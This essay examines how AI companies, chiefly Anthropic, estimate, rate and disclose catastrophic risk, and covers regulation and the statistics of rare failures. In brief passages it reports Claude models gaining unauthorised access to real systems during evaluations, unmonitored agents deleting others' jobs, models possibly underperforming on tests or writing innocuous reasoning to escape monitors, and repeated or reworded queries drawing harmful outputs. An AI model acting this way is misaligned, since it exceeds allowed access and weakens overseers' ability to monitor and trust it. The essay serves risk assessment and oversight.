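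In April Anthropic published a separate analysis of Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and corrected it three days later. According to its changelog, testers had attacked one key component of the company's monitoring system rather than the whole system. Anthropic also clarified that some statements about risk covered only failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. The edits were short, but a reader who thought the whole monitoring system had survived an attack would have trusted it more than the evidence supported.

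In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. A third party's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet, which its testers had deliberately let it access. In all these tests, the models were intentionally running without their cyber safeguards.

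None of this showed a model sabotaging safety research or plotting against its developer, and Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". But it raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, after senior staff had argued on both sides. That was sensible, because a developer whose models surprise it in one setting has less reason to trust its predictions about them in others.

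### How the August report reaches its rating

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers three threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. A detailed commentary by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the company divides this total. In symbols, the main part is

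R = Σ (P × H × U)

where P is the probability that a given kind of misalignment exists, H the expected harm if it does, and U the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic adds up three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, severe misalignment it has missed that would show up across many situations, and severe misalignment it has missed that would appear only in particular contexts. It argues separately that little risk comes from routes outside its list of eight, or from people who deliberately make a model misaligned.

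The formula is sound, but Anthropic uses verbal estimates in it instead of numbers. It calls unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance of unmitigated misalignment is then 0.01 × 0.4, or one in 250. If the same words mean 0.01% and 90%, it is one in 100,000. Both readings are reasonable, but the resulting risk estimates differ by a factor of 400.

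thezvi points out that the ratings have no strict definitions, so nobody can say exactly where "very low" ends and "low" begins. He would have leaned towards "medium". He also noticed that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Since the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, it is hard to see how the total could have deserved "very low".

Many of the arguments also depend on one claim, that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the oversight Anthropic uses to detect misbehaviour. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. If there is a 5% chance that the claim is wrong, and a catastrophe would then have a 2% chance of happening, that possibility alone adds one in 1,000 to the overall probability of catastrophe, however small the risk is if the claim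 is right.

Anthropic gives numerical estimates of the risk from new biological weapons. As thezvi reports them, each capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop one, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these gives a risk between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per group per decade. The overall estimates he quotes, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. The range is very wide, but critics can see which step to dispute. Thezvi thinks the estimate for use is far too low, given how often dangerous pathogens could escape by accident.

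The lack of numbers elsewhere weakens the risk-benefit determination. Anthropic concludes that the benefits of its continued development outweigh the risks, citing its safeguards, its safety research, its support for some legislation and the example it sets for other companies. Anthropic also observes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At 0.001%, the same calculation gives hundreds of millions. The benefits may be large, but a reader who doesn't know which of these probabilities is closer to "low" can't tell whether they outweigh the risk.

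### METR's objection

In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that section using material that Anthropic had not made public, and concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had significant objections to the rigour of the overall argument and to Anthropic's interpretation of some results.

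Anthropic may well have been right about how safe Opus 4.6 was in this respect, even if its argument was poor. METR's criticism doesn't mean that METR had found a high risk. But the rating was supposed to show outsiders how much confidence the evidence justified, and METR, a well-informed reviewer, thought it justified less.

The exchange led to changes. In May, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that took into account the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of its report. The updated review still found the support inadequate, and METR promised a further review if the final text materially affected its opinion.

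By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before. Part of its evidence was a test built from problems its researchers had already solved. thezvi reports that Model 2, an unreleased internal model, found the underlying cause in 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Stating this figure gives reviewers something definite to examine, although 85% is itself a judgement.

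### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not screen any traffic on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the problem did not appear in the records Anthropic normally reviewed.

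After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, though it depends on how well Sonnet 5 can recognise dangerous biology when an expert disguises it.

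Anthropic nevertheless changed its February rating for biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low". It explained that the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms, and that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. This reasoning was sound. The February rating had relied partly on a safeguard that was missing from a large platform for eleven months without anyone at the company knowing, so a careful estimate should allow for other such gaps.

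The August report describes several more failures that caused no known catastrophe but weakened the case for safety. For about two weeks, contractors had access to Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers. An employee's unmonitored agents deleted other people's computing jobs. Anthropic also found that its training process had sometimes exposed a model's written reasoning to the system that scores its answers, in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is doing, and monitors that read the reasoning will catch less misbehavior.

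Such reports can also record information that a threshold leaves out. In May Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts to cross it, whereas significant help to an attacker used to be enough. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help and still fall below the new threshold.

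### OpenAI's internal reviews

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company writes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on the protections and how it checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group uses both to advise OpenAI's leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the resulting decisions.

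Together the two documents contain most of the material for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A full safety case would also have to define "acceptably safe", which OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't do. The hardest part of the argument therefore depends on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and the executives it advises.

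OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier model release. Its 2025 framework does not commit it to regularly publishing a rating of the total remaining risk, so the framework doesn't create a series of ratings like Anthropic's, which went from "very low" to "low". Publishing at release gives the public the information when it starts using the model. But a model can become more dangerous later, as users find new ways around its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and a report published at release won't show this.

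OpenAI's governance framework for European and Californian law covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. The framework doesn't seem to cover other dangers of internal use, such as an employee misusing a model without safeguards.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice requires the fullest record. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The public might see only a summary of this report. Signatories must always assess the code's four named categories of risk, even if they think a catastrophe in one of them is very unlikely.

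California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Because the law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, a developer that considers a risk immaterial has grounds for leaving it out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days.

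| Rules | Must a developer record a risk it judges unlikely? | Do near misses count? | Must it revisit the judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Yes, within its chosen threat models | Only as noteworthy lapses in safeguards | Every three to six months |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in the four named categories | They can be grounds for updating the report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
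| California's SB 53 | Only if it treats the risk as foreseeable and material | Mainly when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls | It must review its framework every year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |

These laws are weakest on near misses. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic's missing classifiers injured nobody and involved no deception by a model, so the company probably had no duty to report them as an incident. The EU's rules on serious incidents also focus on actual harm and serious security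 breaches, although a signatory can be required to update its report on the model after a near miss.

This matters particularly for tail events, because regulators can't wait for the harm to happen to learn how likely it is. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions for the same reason. A regulator told in April about the missing classifiers could have asked all other developers to check their contractor platforms that month, four months before Anthropic's public report.

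Anthropic's proposals for legislation would keep the narrower definition of risk. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules use California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the words "foreseeable and material". A company could comply with such a law and disclose much less about unlikely catastrophes than Anthropic already does, although a law that carries penalties needs clearer limits than a voluntary policy.

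### The limits of disclosure

Fuller reports can create risks. The August report describes which internal conversations Anthropic's monitors read and which they only sample, and thezvi notes its admission that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Thieves could use such details, and so could a future model trained on the report. Companies also have good reasons to withhold details about dangerous biology and unfixed flaws.

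A company can withhold information from the public and still share it with external reviewers, as Anthropic's rules for such reviewers show. But its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to The Next Web. Anthropic instead gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. It produced three criticisms in 24 minutes. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Another was that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents, which it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't take the time to address the first in more detail. A Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest when it reviews a report on Claude models, as Mythos 5 acknowledged,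 and it can't replace an outside reviewer.

A more modest objection is that keeping records takes time. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, but the company later extended the interval to six because frequent rounds left too little time for thorough testing and developing better methods. More paperwork could have the same effect. But recording an unlikely catastrophe needn't take much work. A paragraph would be enough to let someone revisit the judgement later if it gave a rough range for the probability, the main reason for thinking the catastrophe unlikely, and the evidence that would change the company's mind.

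The incentives are harder to fix. Anthropic's executives approve the reports that justify their own decisions, and being candid brings them trouble. After the July disclosures, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar sent Anthropic a follow-up letter listing questions it had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones among the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. Those questions are reasonable, but a company that looks less hard for its failures will have fewer to explain, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

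A legal duty on every developer to report near misses would reduce this disadvantage. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage outright deception. The ban is less useful against vague reassurance, because it is hard to prove that a rating of "low" is false when the company has never defined "low".

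## Can evidence show that a catastrophic risk is as small as claimed?

Suppose Anthropic defined "low" as a chance of catastrophe below one in a million a year. To show that a risk was that low, it could test its models, argue from what it understands about them, combine estimates for smaller steps, or ask experts. All four methods can support a claim that a risk is fairly small, but it is hard to show with any of them that a risk is very small.

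### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model has the same small probability p of a dangerous failure in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record makes a large p implausible, and statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

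Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 100, and three million are enough for one in a million. Supporting a claim of one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one failure occurs.

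Aviation shows how hard it is to demonstrate that a catastrophic risk is very small. The American standard allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. To support that figure from its flight record alone, an airline would need three times as many years of flying without a catastrophic failure.

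The same problem arises with flight software. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that no practicable amount of testing could establish the very low failure rate required. Running several separately written programs side by side didn't solve the problem, because programmers can make the same mistakes, and showing that they don't takes just as much testing. The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, if nothing was known about its failure rate beforehand. They also doubted that adding other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, would be enough to establish the required rate.

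AI developers have the advantage that short tests are cheap. A company can put millions of questions to a model, though long tasks with tools cost far more. After its models broke into real systems during evaluations, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Even if none had contained such an incident, the company could only have concluded, using the rule of three, that the chance of one was below about one in 47,000 per run. Developers can infer more from test data by statistically forecasting rare outputs, but this requires additional assumptions.

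The rule also assumes that tests resemble real use, and for AI they often don't. Even three billion clean trials would provide little evidence about a situation that none of them included. Attackers search for the one request that gets past a safeguard, so their requests aren't a random sample. Users connect models to new tools after release. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, raised this problem about Anthropic's first policy, and added that several models, each below the threshold, might together exceed it. A model might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

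Testers can't start a pandemic as a trial, so they count warning signs, such as dangerous answers from the model. This helps the developer somewhat, since most dangerous answers would never lead to a catastrophe. But the developer then needs a separate estimate of how often a dangerous answer would lead to one, and testing the model can't provide that.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Where tests run out, a developer has to rely on an argument that the risk is small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument may be wrong. If an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance if the calculation is sound. The overall probability is

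P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is therefore the probability of catastrophe given a sound argument, which is the figure the expert provides.

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the risk. This makes up almost all of the total, which is about ten thousand times the claimed figure. In their example, Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe if there is one, and arrive at about one in a million.

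A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw probably understates how often experts err. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill. Experts can also calculate correctly from a bad model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.

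An argument with more steps has more chances to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, started operating, physicists calculated that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

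The argument for the accelerator's safety contained a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the flaw. Their estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion, lower than the original. A flaw in a safety argument therefore shows that the argument never justified people's confidence in it, not that the danger is real.

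A claimed probability can be so small that it means very little, because nobody can be that sure of the argument behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Mangano and a colleague, Steven Giddings, made a stronger case in print by combining several arguments. They argued that such black holes would decay at once, and that even if they didn't, dense stars struck by cosmic rays would have been destroyed long ago. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

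Independent safety arguments are hard to make for AI because so many rely on the same tests, and a second argument adds little if it relies on the same results as the first. Murray and colleagues warn that testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, either because they don't try hard enough or because the model holds back. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. The researchers expect the probability of this failure to matter more than anything else in their risk models.

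One weakness of the formula is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If it were one in a million in the worked example instead of 1%, the total risk would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, and for the Large Hadron Collider they work backwards instead. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and anyone who wants to run the collider should be able to explain why it is.

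One could ask the same of an AI company. If it claims a risk below one in a million and its argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the claim holds only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below one in 10,000. That might be easy to defend for a weak model, but it is much harder for one that can already carry out long cyberattacks, since people who want to misuse it certainly exist.

If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Some critics reply that the true risk could just as well be lower than the estimate, but that is right only for moderate probabilities. The correction matters little when the claimed risk is larger. If a company says its risk is one in 100, adding one in 100,000 makes almost no difference.

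### Building an estimate from steps

Experts find it easier to judge small events than a whole catastrophe, so risk analysts split the catastrophe up. SaferAI has developed the most detailed version of this approach for AI. Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that seem plausible and representative. They then calculate each scenario's yearly risk from attempts, chance of success and damage, as in the expected-harm formula above, but split attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. To get the chance of success, they again multiply conditional probabilities, each being the chance that one stage succeeds if the earlier ones did.

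The analysts first use incident reports and past cases to estimate these factors for attackers without AI. Next they choose benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, to represent a model's ability. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again, giving a best guess and the lowest and highest values they find plausible. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them into a range of possible totals.

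As a check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with many real attacks to learn from. Nobody has comparable experience of pandemics started with a model's help.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. The best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage for seven of the nine kinds. For the other two, expected damage fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used in the estimates without AI, which cut off the long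 upper tail and lowered the average. The treatment of unlikely outcomes therefore affected whether AI appeared to raise or reduce the risk.

The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and their estimates varied more as the imagined model became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Errors also multiply when an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. If the analyst puts each of ten probabilities at half its true value, the product is 1,024 times too low. If each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the true value, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about nine. The 1,024-fold error applies when a shared cause, such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, makes every estimate too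 low.

Stages can depend on each other too. Suppose an attack has five stages. Half the attackers are experts who pass each stage 90% of the time, and the other half are novices who pass each stage 10% of the time. The experts complete the attack 59% of the time and the novices almost never, so the overall success rate is about 30%. An analyst who multiplied the average pass rate of 50% across all five stages would get about 3%. To get the right answer, the analyst would need the probability of passing each stage given that the attacker passed the earlier ones, since anyone who reaches the later stages is probably an expert. In practice this is easy to get wrong, and Anterola and colleagues say that they neglect correlation between stages in their own cyber model.

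Several simplifications in SaferAI's method make tail events look less likely or less harmful than they are. It gives zero probability to routes to harm that the analysts haven't modelled. Its scenarios lean towards attacks that were common in the past. Its ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they miss some of the rare, very large ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge all this and recommend modelling tail risks separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that experts can also overestimate risks by giving too much weight to vivid or much-discussed dangers.

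These models are still useful for finding where experts disagree and which stage of an attack a safeguard should block. They are much less useful for certifying that the total risk is below one in a million, because overlooking a single route with a one-in-10,000 chance would make an estimate of one in a million about a hundred times too low.

### A trial with novices

Experiments on people can replace some of the guesswork about individual steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with risky laboratory skills. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use language models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer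 of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 162% increase.

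Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

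The trial is good evidence against a very large average benefit, such as a tenfold increase, from the models of mid-2025. It is also some evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks don't carry straight over to the laboratory. But it doesn't show that the added risk of a catastrophe is negligible. Even if none of the 77 people had succeeded, the rule of three would only have put their success rate below about 4%. At a 4% success rate, 40 out of 1,000 people who tried to make a dangerous virus would succeed.

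A catastrophe also depends on unusual people. A trial of undergraduates measures the average benefit to beginners, but the greatest danger may come from a trained biologist who lacks one skill, or from a group that keeps trying for years. The trial had too few successes to detect a large benefit that only one participant in a hundred received. Developers have also released much stronger models since 2025.

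Some differences between the trial and a real attack make the result look more alarming. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, and they worked with a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Making a pathogen that spreads and releasing it would take further steps. The result can inform one factor in a risk model, but it can't replace an estimate of the overall risk, which is the product of all the factors.

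### What the experts think

A recent expert survey produced much higher probabilities of catastrophe than any company's wording would suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, in which participants could revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

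The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both averages fell to about 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Many participants volunteered, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most. An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 9.9%. The answer format probably raised the numbers too, since few people dividing 100 points among five boxes would put 0.01 in one. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but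 for a far worse catastrophe that kills around 800 million people.

These figures should not be compared directly with Anthropic's rating of "low" for its own models. The survey covered all developers and all uses of AI over five years, and its 24 risks included unemployment and environmental damage. Anthropic rated the risk that remains after its own safeguards, for a few specific routes to catastrophe. A 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year for all AI. No one knows how much of that risk comes from any one company, and the share could be tiny if most of the danger comes from models whose weights are public.

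The definitions also differ. If AI added 4% to the $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues take as the cost of cybercrime, the extra losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. An expert could reasonably have counted this as catastrophic, but it is very different from the threats to humanity that Anthropic has in mind.

So a company could accept every number in the survey and still call its own risk low. The survey does undermine the more casual assumption that informed people consider an AI catastrophe too remote to plan for, since most of this panel did not, even allowing for a good deal of exaggeration.

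### Are the numbers worth having?

Sceptics think such probabilities mostly reflect the assumptions behind them. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe urge readers to examine the mathematics and supposed pathways behind precise-looking claims. They point to a 2025 RAND study that tried to rule out ways AI might cause human extinction. According to the essay, RAND excluded nuclear war because too few warheads exist, but left open the possibility that AI could secretly produce vast amounts of greenhouse gas. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

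The question is fair, and the writers take misuse seriously and want more attention paid to plausible disasters. Some people who accept the danger also distrust the numbers. Kasirzadeh, who wants stronger safety frameworks, objected that Anthropic's first policy set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification.

But distrust of the calculation counts against low estimates as much as high ones, and a developer who declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release the model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument about risk assessment in general. When a choice can't be avoided and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, since they have nothing better.

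Suppose that releasing a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. By expected value, release is worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. A developer that releases the model without estimating the chance is acting as though it is below that figure, and one that withholds the model is acting as though it is above, though neither may believe this. Some people reject expected value as a guide to rare disasters, but using it narrows the question to whether the evidence can support a figure below one in 1,000.

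A reviewer can assess that question. For some models and kinds of harm, good tests and two or three truly independent arguments might be enough to answer yes. If the benefits were a thousand times smaller, the figure would be one in a million, and it is hard to see how any developer of a highly capable model could support that figure today.

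## How does a small chance per use add up across a large deployment?

Suppose a developer could show that its model has only a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous failure each time someone uses it. That sounds negligible, but people may use a popular model billions of times. As with a run of tests, the chance that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the chance of a failure in one use. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

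1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of failure per use (p) is one in a billion and the number of uses (n) is a billion, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The average number of failures, n × p, is one, but a failure isn't certain because some sets of a billion uses will contain two or three failures and others none. The chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% after a million uses and about 95% after three billion.

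*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one harmful output is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

### Failures that share a cause

The formula assumes that each use is independent of the others. This is often wrong for AI, because every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model has a flaw that makes it fail once in a million uses, and that without the flaw it never fails. The average failure rate is still one in a billion (0.001 × 0.000001). But over a billion uses, the chance of any failure is now about 0.1% instead of 63%, because there is a 99.9% chance that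 the model doesn't have the flaw. If it has the flaw, it fails about 1,000 times.

Both cases average one failure, so expected harm is the same if every failure does equal damage. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the possible shared flaw is much safer, because it makes a catastrophe about 630 times less likely. But it is more dangerous if society can cope with one failure and not with 1,000 at once. For example, a hospital with corrupted records can send patients elsewhere unless every nearby hospital has the same problem.

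A shared flaw is also easier to find than independent failures. If a model passes three million realistic tests without a failure, the chance that it has the flaw drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. If failures were instead independent, with a one-in-a-billion chance per use, the model would pass all three million tests 99.7% of the time. Passing would then be almost no evidence against such failures, as the rule of three implies.

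The formula still works with the average rate when some requests are much riskier than others, as long as users' requests are independent draws from the same mix. It fails when something uncertain applies to every use at once, such as whether the model has a flaw or whether somebody has published a trick that defeats its safeguards.

Insurers worry about this because their business depends on claims being mostly independent. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year, can expect about 100 claims a year. If all the customers rely on one model and only a flaw in that model causes claims, the insurer may have 99 years without a claim and then 10,000 claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, and advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at those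 providers for now.

### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

A harmful output is rarely a catastrophe in itself. Before a dangerous answer about a pathogen can lead to a pandemic, it must reach someone who wants to cause one. The answer must be correct and tell that person something they couldn't easily have learned elsewhere. They also need the skill, equipment and materials to act on it, and suppliers, colleagues and police must all fail to notice. Then the weapon has to work. If c is the chance that one harmful output leads to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe over n uses is

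1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

Suppose a model answers a trillion queries a year and one in a million of its answers is dangerous. That is a million dangerous answers a year. If one dangerous answer in 10 billion leads to a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000. If one in 10 million does, the chance is about 10%. The developer could measure the rate of dangerous answers perfectly and still not know which of these chances is closer to the truth.

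The formula can also overstate how much the risk accumulates, because the later steps of an attack limit the number of serious attempts. If only 100 groups in the world have the people and equipment for such an attack, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year with the model's help, the total chance is about 1% a year. Ten times as many queries from students and novelists would not change that total, because they would not add to the number of capable groups.

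But a capable group can keep asking, and if a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a group that tries 10,000 times is almost certain to get one. Angell and colleagues asked five small safety-trained models 313 harmful questions without using any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

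These figures may be somewhat too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even for a perfectly safe model. But asking repeatedly clearly helps an attacker, and so does rewording the question. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated chance that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer from one in 5,000 to 45%. A low failure rate per query therefore gives little protection against a patient attacker unless the developer also notices repeated attempts and blocks the account.

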